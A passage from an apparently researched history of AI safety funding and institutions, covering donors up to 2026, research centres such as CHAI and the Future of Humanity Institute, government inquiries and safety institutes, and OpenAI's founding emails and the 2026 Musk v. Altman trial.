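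MIRI relied on individual donors, whose reasons for giving are mostly unknown. GiveWell puts MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557, nearly $290,000 more than Farquhar estimated it spent that year, so MIRI could have paid for part of its 2015 growth with money received before the conference. The growth of effective altruism explains its other new income at least as well as the headlines do. Tallinn's funding was largely a cause of the warnings rather than a result of them, since he was already funding the safety groups and then helped pay for the conference.

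On these grades, about half of the growth up to 2016 has a strong link to Bostrom's book or FLI's events, and so does much of the larger sum that Open Philanthropy gave afterwards. The famous warnings have at most a partial link to any of this money. They could have mattered indirectly, for instance by leading people to read the book who otherwise wouldn't have, but nobody recorded those effects.

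### Spending in 2025 and 2026

*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a 2026 model of future donations, starts its base case from current funding of $410 million a year for "strict AI safety", about 230 times Farquhar's total for 2014. It projects another sharp increase within a single year.

A few donors still supply most of the money. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no other private donor on the scale of Musk, who had by then turned to OpenAI. Ten years later Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is more than doubling its AI safety donations in a year, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin also reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to more than triple its giving, to $100 million, and that Longview Philanthropy is already at about three times its 2025 total of over $60 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mainly Tallinn's money, plans to give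 $20–40 million. About 86% of its 2025 round went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Some of these figures come from job advertisements and running totals on websites, so they show only the rough scale.

Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, which is just starting to give on a large scale, the big donors of 2026 have all been in the field for a long time. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from newly converted donors. This is also evidence about 2015, because AI risk has had far more publicity since 2023 than Hawking and Musk ever gave it, and if publicity readily produced donors, there should be many new ones by now. Musk and Karnofsky were both close to the subject before the headlines, and were moved by evidence that serious researchers shared the concern.

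The comparison with 2014 is approximate. The 2026 model covers only philanthropy, so it omits the safety teams inside AI companies, which Farquhar included and which have grown enormously. Most current figures also count grants when donors award them, whereas he tried to count money when it was spent.

What counts as AI safety has also changed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety topic and became a standard way to build commercial products. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Counting all of that work as safety would greatly inflate the current total, but leaving it out would omit one of the field's most successful ideas. Donations for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Farquhar excluded policy work on near-term AI, so he would not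 have counted some of that money.

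## New research centres, an industry body and government inquiries

Between December 2014 and September 2016, academics and technology companies set up five new institutions to study AI and its effects. Unlike FLI's grants, which lasted at most three years, a centre can employ researchers for longer and give officials a known place to seek advice. It can also train doctoral students, who can then build careers in the subject with the help of a well-known university's name.

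| Institution | Founders | Money | Announced | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hundred Year Study on AI, Stanford | Eric Horvitz | Endowment from Eric and Mary Horvitz | December 2014 | Published its third report in November 2026 |
| Strategic AI Research Centre, Oxford and Cambridge | Nick Bostrom, with CSER | $1.5 million through FLI | July 2015 | Its main programme became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI |
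| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Huw Price and colleagues | £10 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust | December 2015 | Active in 2026 and looking for donors |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Stuart Russell | $5.56 million over five years from Open Philanthropy | August 2016 | Received another $12 million in 2021 |
| Partnership on AI | Five technology companies | Member companies | September 2016 | Added non-profit members, one of which left in protest in 2020 |

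### Stanford's hundred-year study

The Stanford study, known as AI100, grew out of the 2009 AAAI panel and was the least influenced by the warnings. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) says he took the proposal to Stanford in early 2014 and the university accepted it that June, before Bostrom's book went on sale and Musk posted his tweets. Barbara Grosz chaired AI100's oversight committee, and Peter Stone chaired its first panel. The endowment should pay for a new report about every five years for as long as Stanford exists.

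Horvitz's plan included the loss of control of AI systems among more than a dozen topics. He asked whether this could happen, how it might come about and what research would help. He wrote that anxieties "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", and suggested that a study might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes could not happen. He was just as worried that premature fear would slow useful research. He thought delays in bringing good AI to hospitals, schools and transport would probably continue to do more harm than the problems others were raising.

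The committee had expected to spend several years preparing the first study, but within months it decided that AI was entering daily life, and attracting public scrutiny, too fast for that. Stone's 17-member panel drafted most of its report in a single day in February 2016. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, admit that the rush left them with a narrower range of countries and disciplines than they wanted. The rush also limited the panel to North American cities. Grosz and Stone don't mention Hawking or Musk, though the two men prompted some of the scrutiny.

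The report came out in September 2016. It covers eight areas of city life, such as transport and healthcare, and leaves out military uses. The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. It wrote that machines with long-term goals of their own did not exist, "nor are they likely to be developed in the near future". GeekWire contrasted this passage with the worries of Hawking and Musk. The panel did call for more public and private money for research on AI's effects on society. It also thought that badly informed regulation "would be a tragic mistake". Two years later, Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as science fiction.

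AI100's third panel used the same phrase in November 2026 to say nearly the opposite. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists twelve main findings, including that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging" and that powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm through cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, names Michael Wooldridge as the chair, and Peter Norvig and Toby Walsh among the other eleven members. All three had signed FLI's open letter in January 2015, so they were already familiar with the debate. But the 2016 panel also knew the arguments about superintelligence. The most likely reason for the change is that there were far more capable systems to study by 2026.

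### Centres at Oxford and Cambridge

By contrast, Musk and Open Philanthropy funded the Strategic AI Research Centre through FLI's competition. When the University of Oxford announced the grant, it mentioned that Musk and Gates had endorsed Bostrom's book.

Bostrom and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, led the new centre. The proposal, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after they were in use. It also argued that governments might need decades to carry out a safety strategy for superintelligence, so somebody had to develop one before such a system existed. The centre would draft and test policies for governments and companies.

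The centre was slow to produce policies. One of its first papers was an April 2016 draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. FHI's publications list dates the finished version to 2022. The centre's main research programme, on the governance of AI, studied China's plans for AI and the relations between governments and the companies building it. In 2018 Jade Leung, a doctoral student there, told FLI that the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term. After three years and $1.5 million, the centre had produced a better account of the problem and a group of people who understood it, but not the policies in the proposal.

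Cambridge's next centre had guaranteed funding for much longer. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, gave £10 million (just over $15 million) over ten years to set up the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). That was about $1.5 million a year, close to what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2014. Cambridge would lead, with branches at Oxford under Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan, and Berkeley under Russell.

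CFI's founders credited the events of January 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh's (2015) announcement, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, described the centre as building on the "Puerto Rico Agenda" and said that Musk's grants had "helped massively boost this field". He hoped that ten years of funding would let the best people expect a lasting career in the field. He was writing for FLI's website, which may have made him more generous about FLI's role.

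The Trust had different motives. It had asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking" on any subject, and Cambridge responded with a proposal that its staff had developed at CSER and CRASSH. The Trust would have funded some research centre in any case. The publicity and the conference may have helped an AI proposal win, but there is no record of how the Trust chose.

### Russell's centre at Berkeley

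Russell had several smaller sources of money before he started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Open Philanthropy lists about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million from Leverhulme, spread over ten years. Most of this was already committed, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without much more funding. He thought the centre could spend $1.5 to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

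Open Philanthropy gave the period's clearest explanation of why a donor would fund a centre rather than more projects. It expected a centre to help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and to give those already committed more time for the work. It also hoped that a well-funded group at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. Its staff were studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and they had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centres. They had not finished that study, and a history of successful fields leaves out the centres that achieved nothing.

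The choice of Russell mattered as much as the choice of a centre, because Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks it cared about. His collaborators included Bart Selman, who had played down fears of an AI takeover. They planned to study how a machine could learn human values from text and video, and how it should handle goals that include terms nobody can fully define, such as "health".

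Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast so it could check its judgement later. It gave only a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, which is quite a low bar for a grant of this size. The donor was presumably fairly content with the result, because it recommended a second grant in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) puts that grant at $11,955,246 over five years. The yearly sum had more than doubled, to $2.4 million, but on its own it would cover only about a third of the budget Russell had once imagined.

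CHAI is connected to the warnings through Open Philanthropy's response to Bostrom's book and through Russell, who had given one of the first warnings himself. Hawking's BBC interview and Musk's remarks at MIT probably added little.

### Slow hiring, few donors and powerful hosts

CFI's founders announced their grant in December 2015. They hoped to have a director in place in October 2016 and expected most research posts to begin in April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement. In AI Impacts' copy of his spending estimates, Farquhar warned that slow hiring at the new centres could hold back the whole field's growth in 2017. He also saw a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when grants supporting FHI and the FLI grant winners would end.

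Most of the centres depended heavily on one donor. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else who was likely to give CHAI substantial money soon. CFI had a longer guarantee in its ten-year grant, but the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* now appeals to philanthropists and companies for support. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1 million grant that funded a director for CSER, the oldest of the centres, for five years from July 2023. CSER said it could not have recruited a director without the grant. AI100's endowment avoids this problem, though a panel that reports every five years also costs much less than a laboratory.

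Centres can also drift towards what their hosts and academic funders value, as FHI had to from the start. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for most of its life, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that its first major project was a European Union study of the ethics of human enhancement. The staff produced the reports they owed and spent the rest of their time on the questions they cared about. In the early years, when FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, they sometimes worked on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Hiring also suffered because outside faculty members on the appointment panels wanted candidates whose work they could recognise.

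CFI's founders had always wanted a broader subject than CSER's, with room for present-day problems such as autonomous weapons. In 2015 Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the centre would have the safe and beneficial development of AI "at its core". It still studies AI in warfare and politics, but its topics now also include consciousness, feminist AI, injustice and the natural environment. The university's description does not mention superintelligence, and Oxford is no longer among the centre's branches. The Leverhulme Trust probably has no reason to be disappointed with this programme, though a donor who hoped to prevent extinction would.

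According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. This is FHI's account, and it gives no reason for the freeze beyond "administrative headwinds". According to The Decoder, Sandberg's report accepts some of the blame, concluding that FHI should have put more effort into university politics and its relationship with the faculty.

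Once FHI was forbidden to raise money, more generous donors could not have saved it. For a centre inside a university, the host can therefore be a bigger danger than the funder. Work on the subject continued at Oxford. In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a programme on technical AI governance in another part of the university (Good Ventures, *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, 2025). The governance programme that had grown out of the Strategic AI Research Centre was already independent, so FHI's closure did not threaten it. Cambridge instead combined CSER and CFI in November 2023 in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, which offers master's and doctoral degrees.

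### The companies' Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. They wanted it to support research, agree on good practice and explain AI to the public. Its first two chairs were Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had both signed FLI's open letter. Timelines Wiki counts the Partnership among the signs that AI safety was becoming mainstream in 2016. This slightly overstates the case, because the companies spoke mainly of fairness, privacy, transparency and reliability, and the Partnership could not compel its members to do anything.

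The companies had good commercial reasons to start such a body regardless of Hawking's and Musk's warnings. They were putting AI into products used by hundreds of millions of people, and a joint promise of good behaviour might discourage regulation. The warnings may have made them more anxious about public opinion, but the only evidence for this is the timing. Non-profit groups later joined. One of them, the digital rights organisation Access Now, left in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes.

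### What governments said in 2016

The White House published its report on the future of AI in October 2016, after a series of public workshops. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not those concerns were justified. In both cases, it should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund research on the longer-term ones. The report also recommended that officials watch for milestones that would show AI advancing faster than expected.

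This is much the same compromise as in FLI's open letter, and it has the same appeal for people who disagree about superintelligence. It works less well if the long-term problem takes decades to solve, as Bostrom believed, because then a government that shared the fears would spend far more on research than one that did not. A separate research plan, which the White House released at the same time, went into more detail and called for work on confining systems that rewrite their own software and on teaching machines human values. Both problems are in the research priorities that Russell and colleagues had attached to the open letter, so the ideas, at least, had reached the White House.

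Grosz and Stone say that AI100's first report "helped shape" the workshops and the documents that came out of them. The workshops took place between May and July and the report appeared in September, so it is difficult to see how it could have shaped them, though the panel that wrote it may have shared its views earlier. If it did, the White House was hearing from people who did not think dangerous machines were likely soon.

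The British inquiry was similarly cautious. In its October 2016 report, summarised in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee worried mostly about bias. It wanted AI systems to behave predictably and called for careful scrutiny of them, but thought further study should come before regulation. It also recommended a standing commission on AI, based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. The closest the government came was creating the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018.

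The Chancellor, George Osborne, announced the Turing Institute in his March 2014 budget, and it opened in 2015. Ritchie and colleagues mention it straight after describing the warnings by Hawking and Bostrom, but those warnings did not lead to it, because they all came after the announcement.

A House of Lords committee addressed superintelligence more directly in April 2018. It discussed machines that "far surpass our own cognitive abilities" and concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Galanos found traces of famous commentators in government papers from October 2016, but the commentators had little influence on the recommendations. Neither government proposed to slow AI down or create the kind of regulator that Musk had tentatively suggested at MIT.

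### The safety institutes of 2023

In 2023, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a kind of body the 2016 reports had not proposed. The earlier committees wanted officials and scholars to study and monitor AI. The institutes hired technical staff to examine the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, including ones that could contribute to a catastrophe.

British policy had shown few signs of moving that way. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future", but no policy followed immediately. His government's 2021 AI strategy discussed catastrophic risks only in a section at the end. In a July 2022 policy paper, it told regulators to concentrate on serious existing concerns instead of "hypothetical" ones. Ritchie and colleagues credit the change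 to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released late that year. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Bostrom's governance programme, so they had good reason to give researchers like themselves more of the credit.

In 2018 the Lords committee suggested that Britain hold a global summit on AI in London by the end of 2019. The government hosted one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. But the Lords had wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI, and the Bletchley summit was about the safety of the most powerful systems, so the two may have little in common.

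The connection through people is easier to establish. Jade Leung, who had told FLI in 2018 that her group was not ready to recommend policies, became chief technology officer of the British institute. She had worked in the governance programme, which traces back to the Strategic AI Research Centre, and that centre was funded through FLI's competition with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The US government chose Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, to lead the American institute's work on AI safety.

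Two careers are not enough to show that the institutes depended on the centres. After ChatGPT, ministers would probably have set up something similar even without the centres, and could have hired machine learning experts from companies and ordinary university departments. But they would have found far fewer people who had already spent years thinking about how a government should deal with very powerful AI. In 2015 hardly anyone was paid to do that, and the people who later were took several years to train.

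## OpenAI: a company founded on the warnings

OpenAI differed from the other institutions of 2015 and 2016 because its founders meant to build the technology they were afraid of. They announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. The founders' private reasoning is unusually well documented because Musk later sued the company, and the case made many of their emails public. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* (2024) collects the messages released up to the end of 2024.

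### From a warning to a laboratory

In the published correspondence, Altman approached Musk first. On 25 May 2015 he wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some sort of non-profit, so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

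A month later Altman proposed that the laboratory create the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment" and make safety "a first-class requirement". When the right use of the technology was not obvious, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy. Musk answered, "Agree on all."

The best evidence of Musk's own motive is a November 2015 email described in Field's guide to the court exhibits, *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat", then "action should follow belief". He had made almost the same claim about AI at MIT a year earlier, and now gave it as a reason to spend his time and money on a laboratory. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?*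 (2015) also called OpenAI an apparent extension of his "long-held feelings" about AI, and mentioned his gift to FLI.

As with that gift, the same belief explains both the warnings and the money, and it may predate the warnings. At the trial Musk said, "OpenAI exists because Larry Page called me a species-ist," according to Robertson (2026), who covered it from the courtroom for The Verge. Page, a co-founder of Google, meant someone who favours humans over digital minds. Commenters on *OpenAI Email Archives* point out that Musk's biographer dates a version of this quarrel to 2013, before Bostrom's book came out. One of them adds that Musk and Altman both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015, so the book may have strengthened a fear that Musk already had.

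Musk's concern also changed somewhat between the speeches and the emails. In 2014 he compared AI to a demon that nobody could control, but in 2015 he and Altman were at least as worried that Google would control it.

### The argument for building it

The founders never set out their case formally, but it comes down to three premises.

1. Very powerful AI is coming, and nobody can stop it.
2. Without a strong competitor, Google may well build it first and control it alone.
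3. A non-profit that spreads the benefits widely would be a safer builder than Google.

If all three are true, a person who fears AI has a reason to build it.

The first premise has held up well, in that AI has become far more capable and no government has stopped it. But the argument also requires that people could not slow AI down, and Altman asked only whether they could stop it. A ten-year delay would be valuable to anyone who thinks, as Bostrom did, that the safety problem will take decades to solve. The founders did have another option. In June 2015 Altman mentioned a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for rules on AI, but he advised releasing it only after the laboratory was under way and offered to leave Musk's name off. The letter might have achieved nothing, since governments had little interest in regulation in 2016. Still, the premise is partly self-fulfilling, because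 anyone who builds AI on the grounds that others will build it gives those others the same reason.

Google was ahead in AI research. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that DeepMind's operating expenses had been around $250 million in 2016. Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading deep learning conference, against 20 to 30 from each of the top universities. But Google also had competitors. In February 2016, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, sent Musk a list of salaries in which Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Karpathy also thought that competitors could copy almost any published advance immediately, which would make a monopoly hard to keep while researchers continued to publish.

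The founders had much less reason to think that Google would be an especially dangerous winner. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Yet DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had helped plan the Puerto Rico conference and signed both of FLI's 2015 letters, and DeepMind was starting to hire safety researchers. Nobody in the published emails explains what Hassabis had done to deserve the suspicion. Someone who feared a careless winner could have tried to influence DeepMind from inside, as Jaan Tallinn had by investing in it.

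The third premise is the weakest. In answers he drafted for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016, Brockman reasoned that if many AI agents have about the same capabilities, the others can keep any one bad actor in check. This would help against a tyrant with an obedient machine. It would do much less about Bostrom's problem of a machine with badly chosen goals, because giving the technology to more people also gives more people the chance to choose its goals badly.

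It also fails if there is a "hard takeoff", an intelligence explosion so sudden that one system leaves all the others behind. In January 2016 somebody whose name is redacted sent Musk a blog post making this objection, and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted much of the point. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He said sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to his message.

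So within a month of the launch, the founders had privately accepted a large exception to the idea they were promoting in interviews. The original announcement had left room for an exception. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces the announcement with the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", but the version on OpenAI's website today has only "as possible".

### A billion dollars, mostly unspent

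Brockman initially planned to mention $100 million in the announcement. Musk thought this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told him to say $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI (2015) announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, but added that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

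| Date | Money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Total that the founding donors pledged | $1 billion |
| February 2016 | Altman's request to Musk | $20 million a year for three years |
| Early years | What Musk gave | About $38 million |
| Non-profit period | What other donors gave | More than $90 million |
| 2019–2023 | Microsoft's investment | $13 billion |

The 2016 request comes from the online archive Tech Emails. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports the $38 million figure from the trial, and Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's account that Musk contributed less than $45 million. On either figure, the donors together supplied roughly an eighth of the $1 billion. Musk's share was more than 20 times what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2014, though most of it went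 to building AI.

The billion-dollar pledge was more useful as advertising than as funding. Musk told Altman that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract top talent. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. The next day OpenAI, which had not yet published anything, raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each.

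By the summer of 2017, donations clearly would not be enough. Sutskever wanted to increase the company's stock of specialised processors from 600 to 5,000, and thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost up to $10 billion. The founders began to discuss forming a for-profit company, and soon disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he said this would change quickly.

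On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman objected. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose. They asked Altman, nearly as bluntly, why he cared so much about being chief executive and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

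Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, after saying that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" relative to Google and that Tesla was the only realistic way to compete. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI converted this arm into a public benefit corporation in 2025 and renamed the non-profit the OpenAI Foundation.

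This history undermines the third premise more than any argument about openness does. The founders expected a non-profit to be safer because nobody would press it for profit, but it could not afford to compete with Google without investors. The board's formal power was not much of a safeguard either. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, and two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

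### Open Philanthropy buys some influence

In March 2017, before the quarrel over control, Open Philanthropy recommended its $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered broader, general support, with a board seat for Karnofsky. He and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for more research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

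Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on this influence. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, which it thought might be the opposite of what safety required, but by 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

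It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. He therefore knew the company well but was poorly placed to judge it impartially.

Some effective altruists disliked the deal from the start. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, objected to the price. In a later forum discussion, *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, one participant defended the grant, arguing that it had made OpenAI easier to influence and led to more emphasis on alignment. He thought the main possible downside was an implied endorsement that drew effective altruists to work there. OpenAI was already fifteen months old when the grant was made public, so the money cannot have created it. It is harder to tell whether the influence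 was worth $30 million, because the directors' discussions were private. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded a rival company, Anthropic.

### The trial of 2026

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case reached a federal court in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. He said Altman and Brockman had "stolen a charity". His two remaining legal claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), he wanted the defendants, who included Microsoft, to hand up to $150 billion to the non-profit. He also asked the court to unwind the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

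OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had discussed a for-profit structure. The emails partly support them. In November 2015, weeks before the launch, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better than Altman's plan, but in another email that month he favoured a pure non-profit. He had told Altman in October that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction", so he clearly cared about the mission, whatever legal form he preferred.

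On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had missed a three-year limit, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed that mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. A lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* said this left open how far a non-profit may restructure itself after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

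The court also did not consider whether the company's work was dangerous. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," the judge told the lawyers, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Stuart Russell, the only expert on AI technology Musk called, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* points out that this testimony did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular promise.

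The documents are more informative than the verdict. They show that the founders' concern about safety was more than publicity, since they also raised it in private and proposed safeguards. Altman wanted a safety board whose approval would be needed, as a "second key", before the release of anything dangerous, and in November 2015 he proposed bylaws requiring the directors' consent for such releases. In January 2018 Brockman urged more work on controlling AI, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". But in the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and listed safety among the ways to keep it. A good reputation helped OpenAI recruit, so in the early years acting on its founders' principles mostly served its interests too.

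They diverged over control. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that each side accused the other of wanting to control AGI. Both accusations have some basis, since Musk had asked for a majority of the shares and Altman's own colleagues had doubted his motives in writing. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told Axios that the trial had been about power and that nobody could believe "love of humanity" was driving any of it. This seems too cynical about 2015, but in less than two years the founders went from fearing that one man would control AGI to suspecting each other of wanting to.

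### Did the warnings speed up the race?

People who share the founders' fears object mainly that OpenAI made the danger worse. As one reader of the emails put it, DeepMind had no real competition until Musk helped to create some. OpenAI then set out to have the best results in the field every year, and its successes gave other companies a reason to hurry. In the charter they published in 2018, OpenAI's founders worried about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI first.

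OpenAI also produced its own competitors. Dario Amodei, who had read applications to FLI's first grant competition, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk says they left because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). If so, they repeated the reasoning behind OpenAI's founding in 2015, but with OpenAI instead of Google as the company that should not win unchallenged. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed FLI's call for a pause. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a merger during Altman's brief removal that November, but they remain rivals.

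By July 2026 Musk accepted much of the objection. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that he had just conceded that he was "clearly wrong" about Anthropic and that no other company had released a model as good. Two weeks later, he told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and that Anthropic had come out of it. He said this had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

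His admission is somewhat credible because it is unflattering, but he runs a competitor, had just lost his case against OpenAI, and was giving himself a large part in history. He also said in the same interview that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to, and that every path seemed to lead to acceleration, which is closer to the defence of OpenAI than to the charge against it. In 2014 he suggested "regulatory oversight" at MIT. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reports that he now wants the companies to review each other's models and does not want the government to do it.

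The defence is that others would have built such systems anyway. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily, and most of OpenAI's early researchers could have done similar work there for more money. Karpathy thought in 2018 that progress came mainly from computing power and data, and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s. If he was right, no single company was essential. OpenAI also gave people who worried about AI a place inside a leading laboratory. When it created its for-profit arm in 2019, it had about 100 employees and listed safety as one of its three main areas, alongside capabilities and policy. Four years earlier, by Farquhar's estimates, company spending on safety would have paid for only two or three people in the whole industry.

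Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years and also made the companies building it more careful. "It would have happened anyway" is a weak defence if it only means eventually, because safety researchers would have wanted those extra years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing, and some evidence could narrow it.

| Evidence | Expected if OpenAI sped up the race | Expected if it made little difference |
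|---|---|---|
| Google's plans and budgets | Sudden increases soon after OpenAI's main results | Steady growth along lines set earlier |
| Unreleased systems at other companies | Nothing comparable close to ready | Similar systems already working |
| Job offers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's early staff | Many would have chosen universities or slower projects | Most would have done the same work at Google or Facebook |

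One could test the claim about safety by comparing companies that hired many people from the safety organisations with those that hired few, to see which began serious safety research earlier and kept it up under commercial pressure. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because companies that already cared about safety were more likely to hire them.

Most of this evidence is in company files, and the trial opened OpenAI's but not Google's. Outsiders have therefore seen how much OpenAI's founders thought about DeepMind, but very little of what DeepMind thought about them. Brockman claimed in January 2018 that Hassabis had originally created the Partnership on AI "to steal OpenAI's thunder". Brockman was a competitor and may have been wrong, but if he was right, one of DeepMind's first responses to OpenAI was to compete with it to look more responsible.

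## Why many AI researchers objected, and how supporters answered

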